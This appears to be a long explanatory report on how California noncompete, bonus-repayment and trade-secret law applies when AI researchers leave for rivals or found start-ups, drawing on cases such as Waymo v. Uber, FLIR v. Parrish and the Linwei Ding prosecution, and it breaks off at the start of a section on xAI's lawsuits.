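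The court also relied on its own 1965 ruling against a pension plan that ended a retired employee's pension for joining a competitor. Federal judges had let IBM take back stock options from an employee who joined a competitor within six months, but they had used the exception that the state court rejected. An AI developer that cancelled a departing employee's vested shares only because they had joined a rival would therefore have a weak legal case. Unvested shares are different because anyone who leaves early loses them, whatever they do next.

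The listed exceptions cover people who sell a business and people who leave a partnership or a limited liability company. A company that buys a start-up can therefore usually enforce a non-compete agreement against the founders who sell it their shares, but not against an engineer who only worked there.

*Edwards* left open whether an employer may use a noncompete when it needs one to protect trade secrets, and whether it may forbid departing employees to recruit their former colleagues. Nossaman's *Reconciling Covenants Not to Compete and Trade Secret Protection* describes a later appeal ruling that courts may not enforce a clause against soliciting customers but may forbid conduct that is wrongful anyway, such as misusing trade secrets, so the clause gives the employer no extra protection. In 2018 an appeal court struck down a staffing company's ban on soliciting its employees, and some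 federal judges have since applied that ruling to other industries. AI researchers often leave in groups, and a California employer can do little by contract to stop the first to leave from recruiting the others.

### Contracts signed in other states

Legislators strengthened the ban effective January 2024. The amended section 16600, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 16600* (2026), voids employment noncompetes "no matter how narrowly tailored". The legislature declared this to be existing law, so employers cannot easily argue that older contracts are exempt.

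A void noncompete clause can still deter someone who does not know that it is void. The new section 16600.1 therefore makes it unlawful to include one in an employment contract. It also required employers to tell workers whose contracts contained such a clause, in writing and by 14 February 2024, that it was void. This applied to current staff and to former staff employed after 1 January 2022.

Section 16600.5 makes a void noncompete unenforceable "regardless of where and when the contract was signed" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5*). An employer that tries to enforce one commits a civil violation, even if the person signed it and worked entirely outside California. Current, former and prospective employees can sue. Legislators reasoned that California has a strong interest in the freedom of people its companies want to hire, wherever those people live (LegiScan,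 *CA SB699*).

California's law would let a researcher in Seattle or New York take a job in San Francisco despite a noncompete, but California cannot decide which law courts in other states apply. Michael Hermalyn, an executive at the betting company DraftKings, moved from New Jersey to California in 2024 to join its competitor Fanatics. A federal appeals court in Boston applied Massachusetts law, as his contract required, and upheld an order that barred him from competing with DraftKings anywhere in the United States for a year. The court declined to exempt California from the order. The outcome of a dispute may therefore depend heavily on the state where someone sues first.

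People who already live and work in California are better protected, because section 925 of the state's Labor Code stops employers from making them litigate elsewhere or give up the protections of California law. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) notes that the section doesn't cover employees whose own lawyer negotiated the contract. Most engineers sign what the company sends them, but researchers with offers worth many millions of dollars tend to hire lawyers, so this exception is most likely to apply to the people an employer would most like to keep.

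### Bonuses that leavers have to repay

An employer that cannot forbid employees from joining a rival can still make leaving expensive, for example by paying a large signing bonus and demanding it back from anyone who leaves within three years. The California State Assembly's analysis of *AB 1697* (2026) links the spread of similar clauses, which charge departing employees for their training, to proposals to ban noncompetes.

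Section 16608, which legislators passed in 2025, bans most contract terms that make a worker owe money because the job has ended. The ban covers replacement fees, lost profits and the employer's visa costs, the last of which matters in a field with so many foreign researchers. The section took effect on 1 January 2026, but a second law, which the governor signed on 30 September, suspended it for the whole of 2026, made pending claims moot, and applied the ban only to contracts signed on or after 1 January 2027 (GovBuddy, *AB 1697*, 2026).

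Retention and signing bonuses remain lawful under the new rules if the employer meets certain conditions. The repayment terms must be in a separate agreement, and the worker must have at least five business days to consult a lawyer. The retention period can last at most two years from payment. The amount owed must fall in proportion to the time worked and carry no interest. The worker must also have the option of taking the money at the end of the period instead, with nothing to repay. The employer can reclaim the money only if the worker chose to leave or lost the job for misconduct.

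Suppose a developer pays a researcher a $1.2 million bonus in February 2027 under a valid two-year agreement, and she resigns after 15 months. Nine of the 24 months remain, so she owes 9/24 of the bonus, or $450,000. If the company lays her off, she owes nothing. If the agreement ran for three years, it would fall outside the exception and the repayment term would be void. She could then sue for her losses or $5,000, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

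A competitor that wants to hire her can pay the $450,000. The law therefore helps an engineer on an ordinary salary more than a famous scientist, whose next employer can afford the debt. Companies can also avoid the section by paying later, because a bonus due after two years of service creates no debt, and neither does a share grant that vests over four years.

In *California's TRAP Reset*, Rosenquist warned employers that workers might still use other legal grounds to challenge agreements from 2026. She also asked whether amending such an agreement after 1 January 2027 would make it a new contract subject to the ban. That question has not yet come before the courts. In *Trade Secrets 2026*, Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026) expect that companies with fewer ways to keep staff may file more trade secret claims.

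### What a leaver still owes

Trade secret law applies to everyone, whether or not they signed anything. California has its own version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has also let owners sue in federal court, and they often bring claims under both laws.

Under both federal and California law, a trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known to people who could profit from it, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The federal act also requires that others could not readily work the information out by proper means. California's definition omits this requirement, so under California law the defendant must raise and prove that others could readily have done so.

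Misappropriation means acquiring a secret by improper means, disclosing it, or using it without consent. Improper means include theft, bribery, deception and breach of a duty of secrecy. For disclosure or use, the owner must also show that the person knew, or had reason to know, that the secret came through improper means or under a duty to protect it. Independent discovery is lawful, and so is taking apart a product on the market to see how it works. A court can forbid further use, award damages and, if the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, add up to twice the damages as punishment.

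Nearly all AI developers also have staff sign confidentiality agreements, which California enforces. These can cover confidential information that is not valuable enough to count as a trade secret, and they spare the employer from arguing about whether a duty of secrecy existed. But a court may treat an agreement that covers too much as a noncompete.

Richard Brown, the employee in *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), had worked for an investment firm in statistical arbitrage (trading on small, short-lived patterns in prices). His agreement defined confidential information to include practically anything usable in, or related to, the firm's securities trading. The exceptions were narrow, and he would have needed documents to prove what he knew before he joined. An arbitrator enforced the terms against him. The appeal court found that the terms would bar him from his profession for life and held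 them void under section 16600.

A court could also strike down an AI developer's confidentiality terms if they covered everything an employee learns about training language models. The developer would do better to list what is confidential, such as unpublished training methods, model weights and internal test results, and to expressly exclude general skill and published work. If a court strikes down the terms, the company can still rely on trade secret law, but it loses contractual protection for information that isn't a trade secret.

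A departing employee also owes the employer a duty of loyalty until the last day of employment. The employee may look for another job, accept one and make plans to compete, but would breach the duty by working for the rival, diverting business to it or collecting documents for it before leaving. The duty does not require employees to disclose a job search, so an employer might keep sharing plans with someone who has already decided to leave.

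### Why knowing a secret is not enough

William Redmond ran PepsiCo's business in California and knew its pricing and marketing plans for the coming year. In 1994 he accepted a job at Quaker, which sold the competing drink Gatorade. A federal court in Illinois, applying Illinois law, kept him out of the new job for about five months, and an appeals court upheld the order in 1995. The judges thought he could not do the job without relying on what he knew, though they did not find that he had taken anything. Lawyers call this reasoning the doctrine of inevitable disclosure.

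California rejects the inevitable disclosure doctrine. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a senior sales executive left the lock manufacturer Schlage for its competitor Kwikset. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no noncompete, and he attended key meetings at Schlage after accepting the new job, according to WilmerHale's *Narrowing of Trade Secret Protection under California Law*. Proskauer reports that the court accepted that he knew real trade secrets, including prices, costs and profit margins. It still refused to bar him from working for Kwikset. FindLaw describes this as the first published California decision to reject the doctrine. The judges mainly objected that an employer could use the doctrine to obtain a noncompete after the fact from someone who had never agreed to one.

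Some companies have tried to revive, under another name, the argument that departing employees will inevitably use what they know. IPWatchdog's *When Trade Secret Claims Become Non-Competes by Another Name* describes *FormFactor v. Micro-Probe* (2012), in which the plaintiff hired a clinical psychologist to testify that a former vice president's brain would inevitably use the information it had stored. The judge excluded the opinion as irrelevant. It may well have been sound psychology, but liability depends on what a person did with a secret.

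The federal act has a similar limit. A judge may order a person not to misuse a secret, but may not prevent that person from taking a job. Any conditions on the new job must be based on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows", and may not conflict with a state law such as section 16600. With good evidence, a judge might keep a researcher off a particular project for some months. Lawyers can argue about when such a condition becomes a noncompete, especially if the project is the reason for the hire.

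An employer also takes a risk by suing too early. William Parrish and Timothy Fitzgibbons were officers of Indigo, an infrared sensor maker that FLIR, a competitor, bought for about $185 million. They left in 2006 to start a company that would mass-produce similar sensors with technology licensed from Raytheon, a defence contractor. FLIR sued, arguing that they could not meet their schedule without its secrets. According to the opinion in *FLIR Systems, Inc. v. Parrish*, published by FindLaw, FLIR's chief executive admitted having no evidence of wrongdoing and explained that "we can't tolerate a direct competitive threat". The trial judge found that FLIR had sued in bad faith and ordered it to pay $1,641,216.78 in fees and costs, and the appeal court agreed.

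Parrish had copied a technical database onto a portable drive before leaving, but its links did not work, so he could not read the data. He destroyed the drive before FLIR sued, and told the company about it himself. The appeal court held that merely having had the file was not threatened misappropriation, which requires words or conduct that indicate imminent misuse. Another California court had found such a threat where the defendant still held the secrets and had already misused some of them. A federal judge took much the same view of possession in February 2026, when dismissing xAI's first complaint against OpenAI.

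FLIR lost in court, but the start-up did not survive the lawsuit. Raytheon broke off talks when it learned of the case, and the founders gave up their plan two months after FLIR sued. An award of $1.6 million will not deter a large AI developer that could stop a rival this way. It probably deters smaller employers, and it gives defendants some hope of recovering their legal fees.

*Silvaco v. Intel* (2010) concerned a customer of a company that had stolen trade secrets. Two former employees of Silvaco, a maker of chip-design software, helped another company steal its source code, the human-readable version of a program. That company built a competing product and sold it to Intel in compiled form, which machines can run but people cannot usefully read. Silvaco had already won against that company when it sued Intel. Patterson (2011), in *End User Liability for Software Developed with Trade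 Secrets*, quotes the appeal court as saying that one does not "use" source code by running the finished program. Sunstein's *Overzealous Trade Secret Plaintiff Gets His Just Desserts* relays the court's comparison with someone who eats a pie without seeing the recipe.

By the same logic, a company that trains a model with a secret method an engineer brought from a rival uses the secret, but a business that subscribes to the resulting chatbot does not misappropriate it. The comparison is harder to apply to stolen weights. Like compiled code, they are unreadable to people, but a developer would claim the weights themselves as the secret, and anyone who runs a stolen copy is using what the thief took. Patterson also notes that a federal court in Utah reached a conflicting result on end users, so the California ruling may not protect customers everywhere.

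### Telling skill from secrets

Hrdy (2019) explains in *The General Knowledge, Skill, and Experience Paradox* that courts in all fifty states refuse to let an employer claim an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience as a trade secret. Yet employers may share secrets with staff without losing protection for them. A new researcher therefore learns skills and secrets from the same colleagues, often in the same conversation, and nobody labels which is which. Judges usually sort them out years later, based mostly on how specific the information is, who else knew it, and how the company treated it.

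In *Diodes v. Franzen* (1968), a case about employees who left to found a semiconductor company, a California appeal court required the plaintiff to describe its secret precisely enough to separate it from what skilled people in the trade already know. A company therefore cannot simply claim "our training methods". State law now requires plaintiffs to give this description before they can demand the other side's documents, partly to stop them from searching a competitor's files first and deciding afterwards what their secret was. The federal act has no such rule, as the Ninth Circuit confirmed in 2025, so a company with a vague claim may prefer to sue under that act alone. It must still identify the secret eventually. In FLIR's case, the company's experts admitted that nobody had prepared a list of its secrets.

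Information that is well known in the field cannot be a trade secret, even if a contract calls it confidential. The staffing company in the 2018 case claimed the contact details of travelling nurses as trade secrets, but the nurses had already applied for work elsewhere and, as Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023) notes, were widely known in the industry. A fact loses protection once the main companies that could profit from it all know it, even if the public does not. The official comment on the uniform act gives the example of a metal-casting method known to every foundry but to nobody else.

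Only a handful of companies can afford the largest AI training runs, and as researchers move between them, an unpublished method can become common knowledge within the industry. If enough people leak it, the law might no longer protect its original owner against the next leak. However, two companies that discover a method independently can both hold it as a trade secret, and an unusual combination of well-known techniques can also be a trade secret.

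The company must also have guarded the information, and courts look at its everyday practices as well as its documents. IPWatchdog lists broad sharing, personal devices and casual emailing among the facts that count against an employer. Judges disagree on how much protection is enough. Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025* contrasts a ruling that confidentiality agreements alone might suffice at the start of a case with a Tenth Circuit ruling that demanded several layers of protection. A developer that limits access to experiments to the relevant team helps protect itself against leaks and will also have less trouble in court than one that lets every employee search every experiment.

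Courts now protect trade secrets that a departing employee has memorised, whereas older courts protected only what the employee took on paper, according to FindLaw's *The Cutting Edge of Trade Secret Law*. Washington's supreme court ruled this way in 1999 in a case about an insurance agency's client list, partly because it saw no reason to treat someone who steals a secret by memorising it better than someone who photocopies it. Claims over memorised secrets are harder to prove, however.

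### One researcher and four things she knows

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco leaves one AI developer for another. She is skilled in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. Her own laptop has a configuration file from a large training run. She also remembers that 31% of the training data in the run's last phase was computer code, and which of the team's experiments failed.

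She can choose sensible rewards, notice when a model has learned to cheat, and guess why a run has gone wrong. These are general skills, even though she learned them at her old employer's expense, on chips that few others could afford. The employer's lawyers would try to claim something narrower, such as an unpublished trick for keeping long runs stable. Their case would be poor if the trick came down to her good judgement, and better if she could write it down as instructions for a stranger to follow.

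The configuration file is the easiest to classify as something she should not have kept. It lists the settings for a training run, and her contract almost certainly forbade her to keep it, even if nothing in it is secret. If the settings are unpublished and valuable, copying the file to a personal laptop may also count as acquiring a secret by improper means. Her lawyer would reply that she had permission to see the file, copied it to work at home and never opened it again. The failure of FLIR's claim about the portable drive would help her. Her old employer would point to *Applied Medical v. Jarrells* (2024), in which a departing employee put files in a folder called "Good Stuff", uploaded them to his new employer's computer and wiped his old laptop. A jury found both him and the new employer liable.

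She should tell her own lawyer about the file and arrange its return. Deleting it quietly would remove the evidence that she never used it, and wiped devices counted heavily against departing employees in the cases IPWatchdog describes. Her new employer faces less risk if it does not know about the file and nobody there uses it.

The 31% figure is probably a trade secret if the company found it through costly experiments, kept it within a small group and never published it. She is allowed to know it but not to use it or pass it on. California courts count relying on a secret in research as use, so even suggesting that the new team start its search at around 30% would count. Her lawyers would look for published mixtures close to that figure. They would also argue that the number is worth little without the old company's data, because the best share of code depends on the quality of the code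 and of everything else in the mixture.

Graves (2025) discusses a related problem. A scientist changes jobs and wants to study a molecule that the scientific literature already describes, but that also appears in her former employer's secret collection of research. If the employer could claim the molecule as part of that collection, it would control a public fact. The 31% figure is different because it is unpublished, but the same objection would apply if the company claimed the general idea of adding more code towards the end of training, which others have published.

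*How Can A Departing Employee Misappropriate Their Own Creative Outputs* (Murphy, 2021) proposes treating employees' own creative work as part of their general skill, so an employee who found the ratio herself could take it with her. This would change current law, under which an employer normally owns what its staff discover in their work. It would also make a research company hard to run, since nearly every algorithmic secret is somebody's creative output.

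Lawyers would disagree most about failed experiments. The official comment on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act says that a trade secret can include costly research showing that a process does not work, which lawyers call a negative trade secret. IPWatchdog's *How to Change Jobs and Embrace Inefficiency* (2018) cautiously advises basing the new project on general knowledge and skill, and says the employee needs "a willingness to start over".

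That advice is safe but hard to follow. If a colleague proposes an experiment that she knows will fail, she can warn the team, which may disclose a secret, or let it waste three weeks on a thousand chips. Her silence may also reveal something if she comments on every other proposal. Her old employer would have its strongest claim if she recited the settings and results of forty runs. It would have almost none if she said only that she was sceptical of an approach, because experienced researchers are sceptical of many approaches and have often forgotten why. Between these extremes, the lawyers would dispute whether what she remembers is her old employer's expensive research or her own experience. She could ask to stay out of decisions about the approaches she remembers best, though at a small company that might leave her with little to do.

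## Leaving to found a company

When a researcher joins a rival, her manager can keep her away from work that involves her old employer's secrets, but a founder decides what to build, often before she resigns. Anthony Levandowski planned Otto, a self-driving truck company, while he still worked at Google, and court records document his last months there almost day by day. Much less is public about Thinking Machines Lab, an AI developer that former OpenAI staff founded in 2025 and that has since lost most of its own founders to OpenAI and Meta.

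### Levandowski's last months at Google

Levandowski joined Google's self-driving car project in 2009 and came to lead the team that designed its lidar, a sensor that measures distances by bouncing laser light off objects. The project later became a separate company, Waymo, which sued Uber in 2017 and asked Judge William Alsup to restrict Uber's work before the trial. His ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiff's Motion* (2017), sets out the evidence available that May.

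In the summer of 2015 Levandowski told a colleague, Pierre-Yves Droz, that it would be nice to start a new self-driving company. He said he had talked to an Uber executive, and that Uber would be interested in buying the team behind Google's lidar. On 3 December he searched Google's internal network for instructions on logging in to the server that held the project's design files. On 11 December he installed the server's access software on his laptop and downloaded more than 14,000 files, totaling 9.7 gigabytes. He attached a portable storage device to the laptop for about eight hours on 14 December, and on 18 December he wiped the laptop by installing a new operating system. In January he copied six more documents to a personal device and told Droz that he planned to "replicate" Google's lidar at his new company.

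Uber executives were by then drafting a list of milestones for that company. Levandowski formed it on 15 January 2016, under the name Ottomotto, and resigned without notice twelve days later. In August Uber bought the company, known as Otto, for about $680 million and put him in charge of Uber's self-driving work. Prosecutors later alleged that he had been involved with a second competitor, Tyto LiDAR, while still at Google (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Former Uber Self-Driving Car Executive Indicted For Alleged Theft Of Trade Secrets*, 2019). Ottomotto bought Tyto in May 2016.

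Google did not notice the downloads at the time. It grew suspicious in the summer of 2016, when more of its staff left to join Levandowski, and one of its security engineers found the downloads around October. In December a circuit-board supplier accidentally copied a Waymo employee on an email headed "OTTO FILES". Waymo said the attached drawings of a board for Uber closely resembled its own, and it sued two months later.

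A company that checks only the last few weeks of a departing employee's activity could easily miss a theft like this one. A review of the thirty days before Levandowski resigned would have found the six documents but not the 14,000 files, which he had downloaded 47 days before he resigned.

### The report Uber ordered before the purchase

Uber expected a lawsuit, and by March 2016 it had hired Stroz Friedberg, a digital forensics firm, to examine files and devices from Levandowski. In April Uber, Otto and Levandowski agreed in writing to defend themselves jointly, and Uber promised to protect Otto's people against some claims from Google, provided they were honest with the investigators about what they had done.

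When Waymo sued, Uber tried to keep the report confidential and Levandowski invoked his right against self-incrimination, but both efforts failed and the report became public in October 2017. According to the report, Levandowski told Uber's leaders in March 2016 that he had found five discs of Google data at his home, and Uber still went ahead with the purchase. He said he had taken the discs to a shredding company, but the investigators could not confirm this.

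A buyer that investigates and finds stolen files can no longer claim ignorance, but not investigating does little to protect a buyer that already has grounds for suspicion. The safer course is to investigate, have any stolen files returned and keep the founder away from competing work until the files are back.

Uber took some of these precautions with other people. A Waymo manager who joined Otto had to sign an offer letter forbidding him to bring or use another company's confidential information. Uber produced no such letter for Levandowski, and told the court it could find no document showing any barrier between him and Uber's lidar designs. It removed him from lidar work only the day before filing its last written argument against Waymo's request.

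### What Alsup considered secret

Waymo claimed 121 trade secrets, and Alsup thought many of them far too broad. The first covered any lidar circuit board with a certain kind of spacing between its lasers. Evenly spaced lasers behind a lens light up points on the road that get farther apart with distance, so an engineer who wants better long-range coverage has to place some of the lasers closer together. Alsup called this "Optics 101". He held that general engineering principles are part of what technical employees know, and that no company can own them.

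Alsup took another claim more seriously after Waymo narrowed it. The small lasers on a lidar board can stick out over its edge, sit back from it or line up with it, and engineers know the advantages of each position. Waymo at first claimed a broad range of positions, then only the exact figure in its own design, which it said it had reached after months of trial and error. Uber's lidar, called Fuji, used the same figure. An Uber engineer testified that the number had little importance in Waymo's design and "was easy to type", but Alsup did not find this explanation credible. Fuji and Waymo's lidar also shared a particular arrangement of boards and lasers that, on the evidence Alsup had, no other lidar used.

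Alsup found "serious questions" on both points, which is enough for a temporary order but does not decide the case. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could protect a specific training setting but not a wide range of settings.

The judge's order was narrower than Waymo wanted. Uber could keep developing Fuji, even with the two disputed features, because Waymo had not shown enough to justify stopping it. But Uber had to remove Levandowski from lidar work and use all its authority as his employer to get the files returned. It also had to account under oath for everyone who had seen or heard any part of them, and list every conversation in which he had mentioned lidar to its staff or suppliers. Waymo had to put up $5 million as security.

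California law did not prevent Alsup from restricting Levandowski's work, because there was strong evidence that Levandowski had taken files and still had them. Uber objected that its searches had found none of the files on its servers. Alsup answered that Levandowski could consult them on his own devices and that such misuse "might be virtually untraceable". Uber dismissed Levandowski at the end of that month for failing to cooperate.

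### The settlement, the sentence and the pardon

Waymo and Uber settled in February 2018, a few days into the trial, so the jury did not decide whether Waymo's secrets had reached Uber's servers or designs. Uber and Levandowski maintained that they never had. Waymo's parent company received Uber shares worth $245 million, according to Gizmodo.

Alsup had meanwhile recommended a criminal investigation, which Arkansas Online calls an unusual step for the judge in a civil case. Prosecutors did not have to show that Uber used any of the files, because stealing a trade secret for someone else's economic benefit is itself a crime. A grand jury charged Levandowski with 33 counts in August 2019. He pleaded guilty to one the following year, and prosecutors dropped the others.

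The secret in that one count was an internal tracking document called "Chauffeur TL weekly updates – Q4 2015" (Chauffeur was the project's code name). It described the project's status and contained no lidar design. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*, Levandowski admitted taking it to benefit himself and Uber and accepted a loss estimate of up to $1.5 million. At an AI developer, the equivalent would be a weekly summary of which training runs were on schedule and which had failed. Such summaries tend to circulate much more widely than source code or weights, but a competitor could learn a great deal from a few pages.

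Prosecutors asked for 27 months in prison and Levandowski asked for home confinement, according to TTNews' *Anthony Levandowski Sentenced to 18 Months in Prison*. In August 2020, Alsup sentenced him to 18 months and ordered him to pay a $95,000 fine and $756,499.22 in restitution to Waymo. Alsup said a lighter sentence would give "a green light to every future brilliant engineer to steal trade secrets", according to The Ghana Report's *He gets 18 months in prison for stealing Google files*. He let Levandowski start the sentence later because of the pandemic, and President Trump pardoned Levandowski in January 2021, before he had gone to prison.

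Google also won an arbitration against him for breach of contract and unfair competition, over both his own departure and his recruitment of colleagues. The award was $179 million, and he filed for bankruptcy in March 2020. The pardon did not cancel that debt, but Uber later agreed to pay a substantial part of it. Few founders could afford such an award, but the risk will deter them less if they expect a rich buyer to cover it.

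### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati resigned as OpenAI's chief technology officer in September 2024 and announced Thinking Machines five months later. Her five co-founders were Barret Zoph, Luke Metz, Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch and John Schulman. All had worked at OpenAI. Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, had since spent some months at Anthropic. OpenAI is not known to have accused any of them of taking its secrets.

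In July 2025 Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, before it had released a product. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) describes the funding as the largest seed round, or first major investment, in Silicon Valley's history. The company's first product, a tool called Tinker for adapting existing models to particular tasks, came out in October, the month Tulloch left for Meta.

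Three members of the founding team went back to OpenAI together in January 2026, and two more researchers were reported to be leaving the next day. Weng left in July, the fourth co-founder to go within a year by Axios's count. Two of those four co-founders have since moved again. Metz joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Tulloch is leaving Meta after staying until it launched its new models and Muse assistant (Albergotti, 2026, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*).

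| Person | Role at Thinking Machines | Left | Went to | Later move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch | Co-founder | October 2025 | Meta | Leaving Meta, September 2026 |
| Barret Zoph | Co-founder, chief technology officer | January 2026 | OpenAI | – |
| Luke Metz | Co-founder | January 2026 | OpenAI | Meta, August 2026 |
| Sam Schoenholz | Founding team | January 2026 | OpenAI | – |
| Lia Guy | Researcher | January 2026 | OpenAI | – |
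| Ian O'Connell | Researcher | January 2026 | Not reported | – |
| Lilian Weng | Co-founder | July 2026 | OpenAI (reported) | – |

Metz has worked for OpenAI, Thinking Machines, OpenAI again and Meta in about two years. A founder who leaves a start-up to join a rival may keep their shares, and so have a financial interest in a competitor of their new employer.

The two companies gave conflicting accounts of Zoph's departure. Murati told staff that Thinking Machines had dismissed him for "unethical conduct", according to a person with knowledge of the situation who spoke to The Information. An anonymous source close to Thinking Machines alleged to WIRED that he had shared confidential information with competitors. WIRED, as quoted by Siegler, was unable to verify this with Zoph. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, wrote to her staff that Zoph had told Murati on a Monday that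 he was considering leaving, that Murati fired him on the Wednesday, and that OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns. Zoph has contested Thinking Machines' account. No court or other independent body is known to have made a finding against him.

The timing fits either account. A company that learns a senior employee may join a competitor might check his recent activity and discover a real breach, or it might mistake an ordinary job search for disloyalty. Google had logs of each download in Levandowski's case, and Alsup could examine them. Neither Thinking Machines nor OpenAI has published any evidence about Zoph, and each had a reason to prefer its own version.

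Simo also said that OpenAI had been working on the three hires for several weeks, so the talks began while Thinking Machines still employed them, which is lawful in itself.

Kahn and Goldman suggest that young AI companies lose their founders because established competitors can offer more cash, more computing power and shares that employees can sell sooner. A former OpenAI researcher who was in touch with Thinking Machines staff told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had more to do with money than anything else. The same person thought that Simo had seen a chance to disrupt the company's fundraising, because investors dislike it when founders leave. That is one outsider's guess about her motives, but hiring a competitor's founders can hurt the competitor even if they bring no secrets.

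The departures have not stopped Thinking Machines from attracting investors. In November 2026 it was preparing to raise $5 billion at a valuation of up to $40 billion, according to Statsenko's Russian article *Start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati prepares to raise $5 billion* (2026, title translated). A $40 billion valuation would be more than three times the 2025 figure, though less than the $50 billion under discussion before the January departures. A third of the team had left by then, some for Meta.

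### Planning a company on someone else's payroll

An employee who leaves to found a company has to settle on a product, find colleagues and raise money, which can take months, while someone who joins a competitor may need only to accept an offer. During that time, the founder may still see her employer's newest results. Until she resigns, the duty of loyalty limits her to preparing the company, for example by registering it.

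A departing researcher may not own the idea for her company. Employment contracts usually assign an employee's inventions to the employer. Section 2870 of California's Labor Code protects inventions that employees make entirely on their own time, without the employer's equipment or trade secrets. But it excludes inventions that relate to the employer's business or research, and most AI researchers' start-up ideas probably do. If she writes her start-up's first training software at home in the month before she resigns, her old employer may have a claim to it. She would be wiser to write it after she leaves, even though this delays the company.

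Recruiting colleagues before leaving is especially risky for executives. In *Bancroft-Whitney v. Glen* (1966), the president of a law-book publisher secretly helped a competitor hire his staff while he was still in office, and gave it information about their salaries. The Supreme Court of California held both him and the competitor liable. Ordinary engineers owe a less demanding duty, and anyone who has already left can approach former colleagues much more freely. A founder who resigns first and calls her team afterwards is therefore in a much stronger position than one who arranges for everyone to resign on the same day.

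Investors also want to know what the founders can do that others cannot. Many of these companies have no product, so investors are paying mostly for the founders' knowledge. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, raised $1 billion for Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and by January 2026 the company had not released a model. A founder can safely discuss her published work and the problem she wants to solve, but not why her old employer's next model will disappoint or which unpublished method she intends to reproduce. Venture capitalists seldom sign confidentiality agreements and may have money in several AI companies, so a secret disclosed in a pitch can spread widely.

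Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than two thousand pages about its AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*). While still employed there, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another, Zhisuan, telling potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge upheld the theft convictions but threw out the espionage convictions, because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing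 AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal of the espionage counts (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing against his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the incubator that had invested in it, and on three related entities.

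A founder may also end up working for a competitor if the competitor buys the start-up. Uber bought Otto less than seven months after Levandowski left Google. California's ban on noncompetes makes an exception for people who sell a business, so a founder whose old employer could not stop her from competing may then be barred for years from competing with the rival that bought her start-up. Sometimes the old employer pays to bring the founder back, as Google did with Noam Shazeer in 2024 through a deal with his start-up, Character.AI, for a reported $2.7 billion.

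### Founders without an accusation

Two large start-ups founded in 2026 have so far faced no known allegations of theft. In August Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's long-time chief scientist, left after 27 years at Google to start Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Earlier in the year David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, left DeepMind after nearly 13 years and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. Nolan reports that Silver's company has raised $1.1 billion in a seed round and is now worth $5.1 billion.

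Dean and Ghemawat designed much of the software that runs Google's data centres. They must know far more about how Google builds large computing systems than Ding's two thousand pages contained, and they committed no offence by leaving with that knowledge. They still have to keep Google's secrets while they design systems of their own. Compartmentalisation can do little to limit what people this senior know, because their job was to understand how the parts fit together.

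Many people in the industry would object to treating founders as a security problem. Anthropic exists because Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020. OpenAI had recruited Sutskever from Google for its founding team five years earlier. Similarly, eight employees left Shockley Semiconductor in 1957 to start the chipmaker Fairchild, and two of them later founded Intel. In a 1999 article, the law professor Ronald Gilson argued that California's refusal to enforce noncompetes helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston. If OpenAI had been able to keep its staff from competing for two years, Anthropic would have started later, or perhaps not at all.

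This is a good argument for letting people leave and use their skills, but it does not excuse taking files. Levandowski could have started Otto without the 14,000 files he downloaded. Uber's side made a similar point in court, saying he was "not someone who has to steal anything".

Remembered secrets are a harder case, and Anthropic's example may be less reassuring than it looks because OpenAI had already published much of the Anthropic founders' best-known work when they left, including the papers on scaling laws and the language model GPT-3. AI developers have since become more secretive. Nolan cites a Financial Times report from April 2025 that DeepMind was holding back some strategically sensitive papers for six months. Someone who leaves to found a company today probably takes more unpublished knowledge than Anthropic's founders did, so each departure may harm the old employer more.

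Employers could make matters worse by treating everyone who considers founding a company as a suspect. People would hide their plans and keep their access to sensitive projects until the day they resigned. If a researcher can safely mention her plans a few months ahead, the company can move her to less sensitive work and agree with her in writing on what she may take.

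## xAI's lawsuits against an engineer and OpenAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued one of its former engineers in August 2025 and OpenAI a month later. It accused the engineer, Xuechen Li, of copying its secrets just before he resigned to join OpenAI, and it accused OpenAI of encouraging him and others to take them. Both cases went to Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco. She issued an order against Li within five days, but she dismissed the suit against OpenAI twice, the second time for good, because xAI had alleged a great deal about its former staff and very little about OpenAI.

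### Li's last week at xAI

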